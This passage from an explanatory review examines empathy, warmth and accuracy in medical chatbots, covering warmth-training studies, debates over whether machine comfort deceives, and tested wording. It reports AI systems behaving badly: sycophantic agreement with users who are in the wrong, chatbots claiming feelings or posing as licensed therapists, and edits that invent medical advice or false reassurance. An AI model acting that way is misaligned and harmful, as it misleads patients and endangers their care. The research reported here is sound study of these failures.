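Training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals, and better on some tests. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, had effects similar to those of warmth training, but weaker and less consistent.

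The preprint came out in July 2025, and *Nature* published the final version in April 2026. The title softened from "makes them less reliable" to "can reduce accuracy".

In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues replied in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the original experiment lacked the most obvious control, which is training on the same conversations without rewriting them. They rebuilt the data as a larger set of 15,870 conversations and trained three small models on it. This table gives the share of medical exam questions each model answered correctly.

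| Model | Before training | After training on the original replies | After training on the warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| Qwen3 | 66% | 63% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 58% | 59% |

All three got worse, and the warm wording made a difference of at most one point. Shi and colleagues conclude that much of the decline comes from training on casual conversations and then testing on exam questions. When they trained the models on warm examples closer to the tests, the medical scores changed by at most two points.

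The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Shi and colleagues used only small models, which lose abilities easily during further training. Ibrahim and colleagues saw this too, as only their smallest model declined on a test of general knowledge. Their cold-style control used three larger models, which largely kept their accuracy. However, cold, concise replies resemble exam answers, so training on them may have protected accuracy in a way that training on unchanged replies would not. Settling the matter would require training large models on the unchanged replies and testing them on messages from sad users with mistaken beliefs.

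Shi and colleagues found that emotion in a patient's message can make medical answers less accurate. When they added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to ordinary questions, accuracy on medical reasoning fell in five of the six model versions they tested. The standard Llama model dropped from 43% to 29%. Sometimes it pointed the user to crisis support without answering the medical question, so a frightened patient could get comfort instead of help. Instructing this model to be warm at all times lowered its medical accuracy even more, from 43% to 22%, although it improved the model's arithmetic.

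Newer and much larger models still have trouble balancing warmth and accuracy. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations of several turns. With ordinary instructions, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Telling them to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in every model but made seven of the eight significantly colder. In a smaller test with four assistants, even a version that explicitly allowed warmth made two of them colder. So a clinic can't rely on one instruction to make a chatbot both kind and correct.

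### Two replies to the chest pain

The patient has pain that spreads to the arms and gets worse with breathing and moving. A chatbot that calms her wrongly might write:

"Please try not to worry. Chest pain is usually just a strained muscle, especially if it hurts when you move. Get some rest, and I'm sure you'll feel better tomorrow."

Nearly every statement in this reply is true of chest pain in general. In *Stable atypical chest pain with negative anatomical or functional diagnostic test*, doctors looked back at 3,588 clinic patients who had had chest pain for more than two days. Only 88 of them, about 2.5%, had a diagnosed or suspected acute coronary syndrome, a group of emergencies that includes heart attacks. If a chatbot sent the reply above to 1,000 such people, it would be right about 975 times. Most would feel better and might rate it highly, but about 25 would have been told to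 rest during an emergency.

Quoting the 2.5% figure would itself be false reassurance for this patient. It comes from people who had booked appointments, with a typical wait of ten days, at clinics that handled urgent cases separately. Someone whose pain has just started and is spreading to the arms is at higher risk. A chatbot therefore has to check that a likelihood applies to patients like the one it is talking to before quoting it.

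A better reply calms by explaining:

"Pain that gets worse when you breathe or move often comes from a strained muscle. But pain that spreads to the arms can be a sign of a heart attack, and I can't tell the two apart from here. Please call an ambulance now. A heart tracing and a blood test can help show whether your heart is the cause."

This reply gives the patient a harmless explanation, the warning sign that overrides it, and the next step. It does not rule out serious disease, as a doctor's cognitive reassurance usually would, because a chatbot cannot do that from a description. The patient may well stay frightened, but by Linton's definition the reply has still worked if she understands her situation better and makes the call.

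### Asking again

Suppose the tests are normal. That night the patient feels a twinge and asks the chatbot whether it could have been her heart after all. The chatbot explains again and she relaxes, but an hour later she thinks of something the doctors may have missed.

Clinicians call this reassurance-seeking, and it is common in obsessive-compulsive disorder and in health anxiety, a persistent fear of being ill. The usual explanation is that each answer brings brief relief, which rewards the asking, so the doubt comes back and the person asks again. A doctor's opening hours limit this somewhat, but a chatbot will answer the same question at any hour, however many times the person asks.

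Research on patients supports the first half of this account. *'No need to worry'* cites studies of highly anxious groups, including cancer survivors and people with medically unexplained symptoms. These patients overestimated the likelihood of a medical cause, and neither plain reassuring statements nor normal results calmed them. Even a good explanation may not be enough if it only answers the latest question. *Doctor, please tell me it's nothing serious* points to a different approach, in which therapists help patients with severe health anxiety see why they tend to worry. This is an effective part of cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on habits of thought. A chatbot taking this approach would at some point stop explaining the heart and kindly point out that the patient has asked about it five times that night.

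Current models may do this poorly. In *FIGS*, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply, as did 99% of the most severe ones. This is partly because most replies in a long conversation come after the first. But a patient who keeps asking the same question also gives the model repeated chances to say what she wants to hear.

None of these studies followed people with obsessive-compulsive disorder or measured what happens when an anxious patient asks a chatbot the same question every night. A test would have to run for weeks and record how often people came back and how worried they were each time, because relief in a single conversation would look like success.

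## Manipulation: the argument that machine comfort deceives

Some critics object to a chatbot's comfort even when its medical advice is right. They say that a chatbot that writes "I am sorry you are going through this" misleads the patient about whether anyone is concerned for her, and that somebody may profit from her mistake. People often run several different charges together here:

| Charge | What it means | With the chest-pain patient |
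|---|---|---|
| Formulaic | The words are a stock phrase | The chatbot opens every answer with "I'm so sorry to hear that" |
| Insincere | The speaker expresses a feeling it doesn't have | The chatbot writes "I feel your fear" and feels nothing |
| Deceptive | The words give the listener a false belief | She comes to think that somebody is worried about her |
| Manipulative | Someone uses that belief to steer her | The chatbot's owner relies on her attachment to sell her a subscription |

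Any of these charges can be true without the others. A receptionist who says "sorry to hear that" forty times a day may feel nothing, but she deceives nobody if patients know that receptionists talk this way. An original sentence can still be a lie. The charges also need different evidence, since insincerity depends on the chatbot, but showing deception requires finding out what patients believe.

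### The argument and the people who make it

Put together from points that several writers make, the argument runs as follows:

1. "I am sorry you are going through this" tells the patient that someone cares about her.
2. The chatbot does not care about her.
3. Because she thinks someone cares, she trusts the chatbot more, or tells it more, than she otherwise would.
4. Winning trust through a false belief is deception, and it is manipulation when it serves whoever runs the chatbot.

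The best-known critics, Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), argue in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* that empathic AI in medicine is "impossible, immoral, or both". In their view, a clinician shows empathy by imagining what an illness is like for a particular patient, guided by an emotional response to her, and this makes patients open up. For example, a patient may say "my headache just kept coming back" in an anxious voice, and tell the rest only if the doctor seems to notice the anxiety. The paper also cites research in which patients trusted doctors who seemed genuinely worried, and in which cancer patients who sensed empathy at their diagnosis coped better afterwards.

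They accept that an AI could become good at cognitive empathy but say it would have no emotional response of its own, and they compare it to a psychopath, who reads other people well and feels no remorse. They call simulated empathy "the opposite of empathy, because it is manipulative and misleading". It triggers the patient's social responses even though nobody is emotionally attuned to her.

The comparison with psychopaths is weaker than it looks, because a psychopath who charms someone usually wants something from them, whereas a chatbot uses its skill for whatever goals its training and its owner have given it. The worry about manipulation is therefore mostly about the owner.

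Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, argues that a reply that takes no effort to produce doesn't show the patient that she matters to anyone in particular. Perry's later work on empathy as a signal develops the same idea.

*The Fundamental Fallacy of "Empathic AI"*, an essay in a medical ethics journal, draws on the philosopher Hegel to argue that a good clinical encounter requires mutual recognition, which is more basic than empathy. Honesty and respect for a patient's autonomy depend on this recognition. The objection would apply equally to a chatbot that only asked "When did the pain start?" and to one that said it was sorry. It is an objection to replacing clinicians, and it gives no special reason to remove the comforting sentences.

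These concerns are common in the literature but far from universal. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* reviewed 101 articles, and 29 of them raised the issue of empathy or the lack of a human presence.

### Does "I am sorry" tell the patient that someone cares?

People often say "sorry to hear that" out of politeness, and their listeners know it. Liu and Sundar thought the sceptics in their experiments took a chatbot's sympathy the same way. Someone who hears it as politeness doesn't take it as a claim about anyone's feelings, so the argument that it deceives them fails.

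A defender of chatbots could go further and say that "I am sorry" is an expression, like a wince, rather than a statement of fact, and so can't strictly be false. Montemayor and colleagues borrow a similar idea from the philosopher Wittgenstein, that "My head aches" is an expression and nobody checks their own winces against the facts. They use it for a different purpose, to argue that we don't infer other people's feelings from our own.

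A chatbot can deceive without stating anything false, just as a patient can fool a doctor by faking a wince. What matters is what the patient comes to believe, and that varies between patients. Montemayor and colleagues raise the case of people with mild-to-moderate dementia, who may believe that the empathy is real and benefit from it. In *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views on medical AI, one participant wanted developers to "protect and not mislead vulnerable patients" when bots simulate empathy, but also saw a use for such bots when no staff or family were available.

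The wording also matters. Patients can take "I am sorry to hear that" as good manners, but it is harder to take "Oh, dear friend. I see you" that way. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) quotes the second line from a chatbot's reply to a simulated client whose mother had died. So the premise holds for some patients and some sentences, and a clinic can't assume that every user of its chatbot will be sceptical.

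### Does the chatbot care?

Howcroft and colleagues point out that the objection "AI cannot feel" sets a stricter standard than clinical empathy does, and that an AI system can plausibly meet the clinical standard.

This reply works only if the patient has the clinical definition in mind, because "care" has to mean the same thing in the first two steps of the argument. If the chest-pain patient takes "I am sorry you are going through this" to mean that somebody feels for her, her belief is false even though a textbook leaves feeling out of the definition. But she may take it to mean that the chatbot has grasped how serious this is and will help. The chatbot can make that true by noticing the pain in her arms and telling her to call an ambulance.

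Montemayor and colleagues argue that an AI has no intention to help anyone, so it can "care" for patients only by accident. But developers train these systems, over many comparisons, to respond helpfully to frightened people. If a system does so reliably, its help is hardly accidental. The critics need to show that reliable help without a motive falls short of care, which is harder to establish.

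They also concede more than their title suggests. They say the person giving empathy needs no special inner feeling, and that the clinical benefits depend on the patient feeling empathised with. Their case against the chatbot therefore rests on the claim that it lacks the right kind of attention and motivation. They published before ChatGPT existed and pictured an AI that matches a patient against rules about hypothetical cases, but they mean the objection to apply to any future machine, even a conscious one.

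Whether an AI system could have states like caring is in dispute. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* holds that AI, at least in its current form, shares neither joy nor sorrow, so any reply claiming to share an experience is untruthful. Others take no position. Even while the question is unsettled, a clinic with no good reason to think its chatbot feels sorrow shouldn't encourage patients to believe that it does, just as a shop shouldn't sell an untested ring as gold.

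### Does comfort win trust it doesn't deserve?

This is the weakest step, because there is little evidence for it and some against it. The research that Montemayor and colleagues cite on trust and disclosure concerns human doctors. When Seitz added comforting lines to a symptom checker, people found it warmer but did not trust it more overall. Kadambi and colleagues also found that expressing more shared feeling did not increase trust. If comfort doesn't raise trust, it can't be winning trust by deceit. But the participants were mostly young volunteers with no real symptoms at stake, and a lonely or confused patient could respond differently.

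People do seem to tell machines things they would keep from a person, apparently because they know it is a machine. *In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, cites research in which people disclosed more to virtual agents because they worried less about being judged, and two participants in *Cautious optimism* gave the same reason for preferring a machine. If the chest-pain patient mentions her cocaine use to a chatbot because no human will think less of her, a true belief has led her to disclose it.

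However, people can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it is a machine. Inzlicht and colleagues describe users of the companion app Replika who regard their chatbots as boyfriends or girlfriends, and compare them to viewers engrossed in a television character. They also cite a study in which people who confided in a chatbot felt as good afterwards as people who confided in another person.

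Critics see the same attachment as a mistake. In *The compassion illusion*, an opinion article, Ajeesh and Joseph (2025) define the illusion as "a condition where emotional recognition is mistaken for emotional resonance". A chatbot recognizes that someone is sad, and the person feels that it shares the sadness. Ajeesh and Joseph fear that people will get used to comfort that is always available and never awkward, and find friends and doctors disappointing by comparison.

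The article supports this argument by claiming that when a machine's cues are convincing, the brain's social circuits can't tell "between code and consciousness". That is too strong, because people do tell the difference when informed. The article itself cites research in which people rated a supportive message as less sincere once they learned that an AI had written it, although the wording was identical. A better question is whether that knowledge fades over months of nightly conversations, but the article has no data on this.

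A direct test would give two groups the same comforting chatbot, convince one group that it might have feelings and the other that it has none, and compare how much each group trusts the chatbot and confides in it. Nobody seems to have tried this with patients.

### Is it wrong if it helps?

*In praise of empathic AI*, published in February 2024, makes the case for machine comfort. The psychologists Michael Inzlicht, Daryl Cameron and Paul Bloom wrote it with the philosopher Jason D'Cruz. They had disagreed in the past about whether empathy is a good thing. They leave aside whether an AI can have empathy and ask whether people who receive its comfort feel better. In their own trials, ChatGPT avoided three known human failings. It didn't tire of expressing empathy, favour some groups over others, or treat people unfairly to benefit the person it was comforting. These were informal trials with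 a handful of prompts, so they show what ChatGPT could do but little about how patients would fare.

The defenders write that using empathic AI without telling people is "dishonest and manipulative", and that no technology should depend on "human naivete" to work. So they accept the moral principle in the last step of the argument, but deny that it applies to comfort from a chatbot that people know is a chatbot.

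Montemayor and colleagues think it may still be acceptable for a competent patient to use something like a "smart journal" that reflects her feelings back to her, as long as she knows what it is. But they question calling this empathy and suggest "AI feedback on emotions" instead. They are concerned about hospital budgets, because even if the software fools no one, describing it as empathic could make it easier for managers to pay for fewer hours of human care, and patients may stop expecting a person to respond to their suffering.

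The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest, once the exceptions each allows are counted. Both reject undisclosed machine comfort, and both can accept some disclosed kinds. They differ mainly over what honest machine comfort is worth and how it will affect the comfort people give.

Disclosure harms some services more than others. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) distinguishes uses in which a patient only needs help from those in which she has to feel truly cared for, such as psychotherapy and long-term treatment of chronic illness. A conversation about chest pain should end with a call to an ambulance within minutes, and it can succeed without the patient believing that anyone cares about her. In psychotherapy, that belief may be part of why the treatment works.

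In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, Mark Thornton compares AI empathy to a placebo, an inert treatment, such as a sugar pill, that makes patients feel better because they expect it to. Thornton argues that even clear benefits may not justify using AI for empathy, just as they may not justify a placebo. A doctor who hands out sugar pills as painkillers may relieve real pain, but she has lied, and patients who find out may doubt her next prescription. Likewise, the chest-pain patient who felt better because she thought somebody was worried about her might doubt the advice once she learns that nobody was.

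The analogy holds only to the extent that comfort depends on a false belief. If patients still felt better after the doctor said "this is sugar", she could offer the pill honestly. Chatbot comfort seems to work partly like that. When Ruben and colleagues put the chatbot's own name on its replies instead of a doctor's, empathy ratings fell by only 0.35 points out of 5. That drop is a rough estimate of how much of the perceived warmth depended on believing a doctor had written the replies. However, the raters were only imagining themselves as patients, and their empathy ratings don't measure relief.

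### "Deceptive empathy" in counselling

Iftikhar and colleagues, most of them at Brown University, used the phrase "deceptive empathy" in a study of language models acting as counsellors. Over 18 months, seven trained peer counsellors from an online support service wrote prompts telling various models to follow cognitive behavioural therapy. They tested the models on themselves in 110 sessions and discussed the results in about 60 group meetings. The researchers also had a model write the counsellor's replies in 27 real counselling conversations that the participants had agreed to make public. Three licensed psychologists judged these replies against professional codes of ethics.

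The researchers sorted the problems into 15 kinds of violation under five themes. Two of the 15 come under deceptive empathy. One is using phrases such as "I hear you" and "I understand" to appear human. The other is a "pseudo-therapeutic alliance", in which the model poses as a companion or talks about itself to build a bond. A therapist might tell a patient who couldn't sleep, "I've had some sleepless nights myself", as one psychologist explained, but a model that said this would be making up the experience.

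The number 15 counts types, so it doesn't measure how often any of this happened. The evidence for deception is also indirect. In the 27 sessions, the client's words came from an old transcript, so no client ever read the model's replies or believed anything about them. In the other 110, the counsellors knew they were testing software. The study shows that practitioners consider such phrases deceptive, but the paper comes close to making them deceptive by definition, since it says a model has no self and so necessarily deceives when it refers to itself. Iftikhar and colleagues say that future work should involve patients. The models were also old, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.

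The practitioners all called simulated warmth and self-disclosure "unethical design features". Yet when a chatbot told a lonely, depressed client that it was unable to help, one of the psychologists called this abandonment and said it should have given a crisis number "with empathy and compassion". A chatbot could meet both demands by responding to the client's distress without claiming feelings of its own, but the paper doesn't report whether the practitioners would accept that.

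A chatbot's false claim to be qualified is a much clearer case of deception than its expressions of comfort, because it holds no licence, whatever a machine can or can't feel. Iftikhar and colleagues describe a "Therapist" character on the companion service Character.AI that presented itself as a licensed counsellor, above a small notice that it was not a real person. It had taken part in over 40 million conversations. According to Quartz, the American Psychological Association asked the US Federal Trade Commission in 2025 to investigate chatbots that market themselves as therapists.

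### Steering by agreement

A chatbot can influence people without claiming to feel anything, by taking their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, three sets of messages and checked whether the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

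| Messages | How often humans endorsed the user | How often the models did |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for everyday advice | 39% | 48% more than humans |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature | No comparison | 47% |

The study's headline result is that AI sided with users 49% more often than people did. Stanford University (2026), where most of the researchers work, says this figure combines the advice requests and the Reddit posts. The 49% is probably a gap in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and no rate can be 49% larger than zero. If so, the models endorsed the user in about 87% of the advice requests, and humans did in 39%.

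The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or didn't. After eight rounds, those whose model had sided with them felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the model more and were 13% more likely to want to use it again.

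The researchers also compared warm, human-like replies with neutral ones, and the style made no difference to how far people changed their minds. In addition, they told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the AI less, but its agreement swayed them just as much. Disclosing that a reply comes from an AI, which both sides of the ethical debate rely on, may therefore prevent a false belief about the author without reducing the author's influence.

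In a medical chat, it would be dangerous to answer a patient who writes, "I've decided to sleep on it and see how my chest feels tomorrow", with "That sounds sensible, you know your own body." That reply expresses no sympathy and claims no feeling. "I'm so sorry, that sounds frightening. Please don't wait, call an ambulance now" is much warmer, yet it firmly opposes the patient's plan to wait. Warmth and agreement can still occur together, as they did in some of the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm.

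The study did not cover medicine, and people may be less attached to a theory about their symptoms than to their side of a quarrel. It also had no neutral condition, so part of the gap may come from the disagreeing model, which made people reconsider. Agreeableness may also explain why chatbots outscore doctors on empathy, as Quartz suggests, but in the replies that Ruben and colleagues coded, chatbots differed from doctors more in signs of attention and of having time than in validation.

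Sycophancy could be manipulation even if nobody planned it. Cheng and colleagues think that training models to satisfy users has probably pushed them towards agreement, and they note that developers have little reason to change this while it brings people back. Someone who knows that a practice misleads customers and keeps it because it is profitable is at least close to manipulating them.

### A chatbot that patients found pushy

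The nearest thing to a field report from ordinary health care concerns Asa, an "AI receptionist" that invites patients of a doctors' surgery in Islington, North London, to book cervical screening over WhatsApp. The local health service ran the pilot with the technology company SPRYT and the University of Surrey to get more women to attend (Say, *North Central London ICB uses WhatsApp with AI for cancer screening appointments*). *Patient perceptions of rapport in a health appointment booking chatbot* (Dippold, Ghosh and Mold, 2026) draws on interviews with seven patients there and a survey of 300 people eligible for screening.

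University of Surrey's *Pushy NHS chatbots risk putting patients off screening appointments, researchers warn* (2026) summarises patients' reactions to the chatbot Asa. Some called it "friendly", "kind" and "not forceful". Several found it easier to tell a chatbot with a woman's name than a male receptionist that they had to cancel because of their period. But many found follow-up messages within 24 hours intrusive, and described "Let's book you in" as aggressive. Patients with mental health problems or demanding caring duties felt it was unfair to expect a quick answer.

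A patient who finds "Let's book you in" aggressive is objecting to pressure. She has not been misled, because she can see what the chatbot is trying to get her to do. The remedy is to send fewer messages and phrase them as offers. Most patients would probably share the purpose of the messages, since screening can prevent cancer, although the surgery also had its own target to meet.

Another of Asa's lines is closer to the deception argument. It told patients that they could chat to it as if it were a real person, and many found this suspicious. In the invitation used in autumn 2024, the same sentence disclosed that Asa was not human. Patients apparently distrusted the offer to pretend, which suggests that even an honest chatbot can arouse suspicion by inviting people to treat it as something it isn't. The university's summary doesn't include the number of people who reacted this way.

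Dippold and colleagues were studying rapport and did not ask patients whether they felt manipulated, and neither did any of the other studies of medical chatbots discussed so far. Seitz came closest by asking whether the chatbot seemed to be play-acting to please patients, but patients can think a chatbot is play-acting without thinking it is trying to get something from them. To measure perceived manipulation properly, researchers would need to ask patients whether the chatbot seemed to be using their feelings to get them to do something, and whose interests they thought it served.

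Even a good questionnaire would miss the most successful manipulation, because people don't notice it. Cheng's participants often described the models that flattered them as "objective", "fair" or "honest". To detect it, researchers would have to compare what patients do, such as whether they call an ambulance, with what they would have done after a plainer reply.

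## Wording that has been tested: how to comfort without claiming to feel

The evidence for better wording covers five remedies: naming the patient's situation instead of claiming to share the feeling, offering concrete help, matching the tone to the urgency, letting users choose the tone, and having a clinician write the answer while a model only edits it. This evidence comes from ratings, error counts and users' complaints. None of the studies so far has measured whether a chatbot's wording changes how soon a patient with chest pain calls for help.

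### Naming the situation

The experiments by Rubin and by Kadambi favour sentences like "that sounds frightening" over "I feel your fear", while those by Jiang and by Liu and Sundar tend to favour the second kind. The main advantage of describing the situation is that it makes no claim about the chatbot for readers to disbelieve. It may not comfort them more, and nobody has compared the two sentences among patients with symptoms of their own.

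A sentence can comfort even when its writer claims no feeling, and an experiment with human comforters suggests that the writer's feelings matter less than one would expect. For *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, researchers asked 968 adults, a sample resembling the US population in age, sex and ethnicity, to comfort a chatbot. Each had three four-minute conversations, 2,904 in total, with GPT-4o, which played someone in trouble, for example after losing a job or learning that a parent had cancer.

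A language model scored the participants' messages. Participants gained points for asking the other person to say more, acknowledging feelings and showing that they had understood. They lost points for giving unrequested advice, talking about themselves and playing down the other person's feelings.

People who described themselves as highly empathic scored no better than anyone else, and their self-descriptions explained at most 0.4% of the variation in scores. After their conversations, 87% of participants thought they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the model rated only 9% that highly. The researchers call this the silent empathy effect, in which people feel for someone but fail to get it across.

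They also tested whether people could learn to do better. Between conversations, an AI coach gave some participants feedback on their messages, others watched two videos of under a minute each, some got both, and the rest got neither. The videos raised overall scores by 0.55 standard deviations, the coach by 0.98 and the combination by 1.26. Most individuals still didn't improve by more than measurement error could explain, though 22% did with the coach, compared with 3% of those who had no training.

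Because a model scored the conversations, the researchers compared its scores with the judgments of 150 people, who read pairs of conversations and chose the more empathic one. People agreed with the model 93% of the time when the scores differed by ten points, but only 51% of the time when they differed by one. The coach raised scores by an average of 2.9 points. The researchers estimate that an observer would prefer the coached conversation about two-thirds of the time, although their fitted curve gives about 58%. An ordinary reader would therefore often miss the improvement.

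The coach did not make people sound alike. Participants copied one of its suggested sentences whole in about 1% of later conversations, though in about a quarter they reused a three-word phrase, such as "it sounds like". The researchers also measured how much each message differed in meaning from the most similar message by someone else, where 0 means identical. Typical human conversations averaged 0.44, and four language models playing the comforter averaged between 0.18 and 0.20. The best-scoring human conversations were at 0.35 to 0.38, so people who comfort well seem to say somewhat more similar things.

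None of the three behaviours that earned points requires a chatbot to claim feelings. But the scoring would need to change for medicine, because it penalises unrequested advice, and the chest-pain patient most needs to be told to call an ambulance. The experiment also used a program to play the person in trouble, so it can't show that these behaviours make people feel better.

### Offering help, matching urgency and choosing a tone

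Offering help reduced the perceived authenticity of Seitz's nameless chatbot less than its other comforting lines did, but the offer was vague ("I will give my best to help you"). If the offer is specific, such as help with writing a list of medicines for the ambulance crew, the patient can check whether the chatbot keeps it. Nobody has compared specific offers with vague ones.

The evidence for matching tone to urgency comes from what people say they want, and the parents in Huang and colleagues' study disagreed about how much warmth is right in an alarming situation. No experiment described so far has varied urgency and tone together. Putting the most important sentence first needs less evidence, since a reader who stops early will still have read it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that a February update made ChatGPT do this more reliably when people ask for advice.

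ChatGPT users can also set how warm it sounds. That suits readers who disagree as much as those parents did, but people may choose flattery along with warmth, as most participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment did. A setting that changed only the tone would avoid this, but the tests in *FIGS* suggest that developers still find it hard to adjust warmth and agreement separately. The default tone matters most in an emergency, such as a heart attack, because people won't stop to change the settings.

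### A doctor writes and a model edits

Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Collaboration*, tested whether a model could add warmth to an answer that a doctor had already written. They took 163 messages that men had sent through a hospital's patient portal after surgery for prostate cancer, together with the doctors' replies, which averaged 66 words. Four models (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and smaller versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen) then produced replies in three ways:

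- from scratch, seeing only the patient's question
- by editing the doctor's reply under a simple instruction to make it more empathetic and keep its meaning
- by editing it under strict rules, which banned new medical facts, new advice, false reassurance and alarming language, and asked for roughly the same length.

Two language models compared doctors' original replies with edited versions and judged which was more empathetic, with ties allowed. Both rated the edited reply higher in more than 90% of pairs, regardless of which model had done the editing or which instruction was used. When the doctor's reply won, it was often because it included something personal. The editing sometimes deleted such details, such as a reference to an earlier conversation with the patient.

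The judges are the weak point of this result. They agreed moderately with three patients who had had the same operation, with scores of 0.57 and 0.55, and their instructions didn't define empathy. They also disagreed with each other. When Mistral wrote the replies, one judge preferred the edited replies in 54% of pairs and those written from scratch in 7%, while the other preferred those written from scratch in 75%.

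To check accuracy, the researchers had Gemini split each reply into separate medical facts and compare the two lists. Suppose the doctor wrote only "Your test result is 4.2", and the edited version reads "I'm sorry you're worried. Your test result is 4.2, and we should repeat the test next month." The editor has kept one fact out of one, but only one of the two facts in the new version comes from the doctor. Across all 163 replies, with the simple instruction, Gemini's figures were

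doctor's facts kept: 855 / 934 = 92%

edited reply's facts that came from the doctor: 1,081 / 1,194 = 91%

The other three models lost 20% to 22% of the doctors' facts, and 21% to 25% of the facts in their versions were new. These figures somewhat overstate the changes, because the automatic check sometimes mistook a rewording for a change. When two researchers reviewed the facts it had marked as missing from Llama's edits, they agreed with the check on 73% of them.

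Two urologists read the 163 edits Llama made under the simple instruction and flagged 32 for possible fabrication or clinical inaccuracy. In 13 cases the model had added a follow-up recommendation that the doctor never made. Others contained guesses, mistakes or unnecessary advice, such as suggesting a seat with more cushioning. Two contained false reassurance, and two raised needless fear. An added "do come in if you're concerned" can make a patient worry and book an appointment he doesn't need, even though it may seem kind.

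Asking for more warmth made this worse. When the researchers changed the instruction from "empathic" to "high empathic" and then "extreme empathic", the share of Gemini's facts that came from the doctor fell from 91% to 80% and then 78%, though Gemini kept about the same share of the doctor's facts. The problem was worst with short replies, apparently because the models treated them as incomplete and added material. Warmth can therefore produce errors even when the patient is neither sad nor mistaken, because a longer and kinder reply has more room for invention.

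The strict rules helped. Luo and colleagues compared all three methods, using Gemini, on the 14 questions that a model could answer without the patient's records:

| How Gemini produced the reply | Doctor's facts kept | Reply's facts that came from the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Edited under strict rules | 99% | 93% |
| Edited under the simple instruction | 95% | 89% |
| Wrote it from scratch | 39% | 40% |

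This comparison favours editing, because the editor starts with the same answer the researchers use to score it. A reply written from scratch could be medically sound and still share few facts with a doctor's 66 words, so the bottom row shows how often a model's reply differs from the doctor's, not how often it is wrong. Fourteen questions is also a very small sample, and the urologists' review covered the simple instruction, so no clinician's assessment of the strict rules is available.

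The evidence for having a model edit a doctor's draft is still the most useful of its kind, because it includes counts of how added warmth changes the medical content. Having a doctor revise a model's draft did well on empathy in the intensive-care study, but the doctor then has to catch any facts the model invented. With editing, the doctor decides the content before the model adds anything, though someone still has to check the result. Patients might also accept "your doctor wrote this, and software adjusted the tone" more readily than Reis's readers accepted a joint label, but nobody has tested that wording with patients.

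### Training a model on kind and rude answers

A clinic without a doctor to write each reply might want a model trained to reply in the right manner. In *Empathy by Design*, Umucu, Solis and colleagues (2025) tried to build one for people who care for relatives with Alzheimer's disease. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, while keeping the model close to its original state. If the original model was twice as likely to write the kind answer as the rude one, training pushes that ratio above two.

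The researchers had a language model write a preferred and a rejected answer to each of 1,000 questions. They told it to use complex terms, prescribe medication and adopt a "rude, cold tone" in the rejected answer. The preferred answer was to be half as long, with simple words, no prescriptions and a "friendly, sympathetic tone". They then trained three small open models on the pairs and tested them on 500 other questions.

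All three models scored higher for empathy afterwards. In the paper's table, Llama's score rose from 0.696 to 0.725 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the text gives 0.71 to 0.83. The other two rose from 0.522 to 0.720 and from 0.707 to 0.756. Scores for factual correctness also rose, with Llama's going from 0.730 to 0.782.

Software did all the scoring. A language model rated empathy and correctness, and a readability formula and a classifier covered the other measures. A language model had also written the test questions and the reference answers. No caregiver, patient or clinician rated a reply, and Umucu and colleagues leave feedback from caregivers to future work. The preferred answers were kinder, shorter, simpler and more cautious all at once, so it is impossible to tell what the models learned. Real chatbots are seldom rude, so training them to avoid rudeness may help little.

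Another problem is that the sample of a preferred answer opens with "I totally get it" before saying that caring for someone with such symptoms can be overwhelming. The second half describes the caregiver's situation, but many readers won't believe the opening claim to understand. No person judged the answers, so nobody could flag this.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, publish documents that set out how their models should behave, and use those documents in training. Both companies admit that their models don't always comply.

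OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) addresses claims of feeling mostly through sample replies. In one example, a user who feels a bit sad asks how the assistant is doing. OpenAI approves of a reply in which the assistant says it is sorry the user feels down and offers to talk. It rejects a reply in which the assistant jokes that cosmic rays get it down too, labeling it "Pretending to have feelings". It also rejects a flat statement that the model has no feelings as "Not natural or empathetic".

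For conversations about mental health, OpenAI tells the assistant to acknowledge feelings but avoid "unrealistic reassurances" and "pretending to know what the user is going through". One approved reply to a suicidal user includes "Feeling like you've let people down can be incredibly painful", which describes the situation much like "that sounds frightening" does. In general conversation, OpenAI wants the assistant to be friendly without "therapy speak". This is a guideline, the weakest kind of rule in OpenAI's document, so a clinic building a chatbot on OpenAI's models can make the chatbot warmer or cooler.

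The rule for medical questions is about content. The assistant should inform without giving a definitive diagnosis and say when to see a doctor. OpenAI's sample answer to someone who gets dizzy on standing up explains the likely cause and contains no sympathy, which fits Randhawa's rules for minor symptoms described neutrally. According to its release notes, OpenAI has since revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026. The main changes concern teenagers, false premises and being clear about the assistant's limits.

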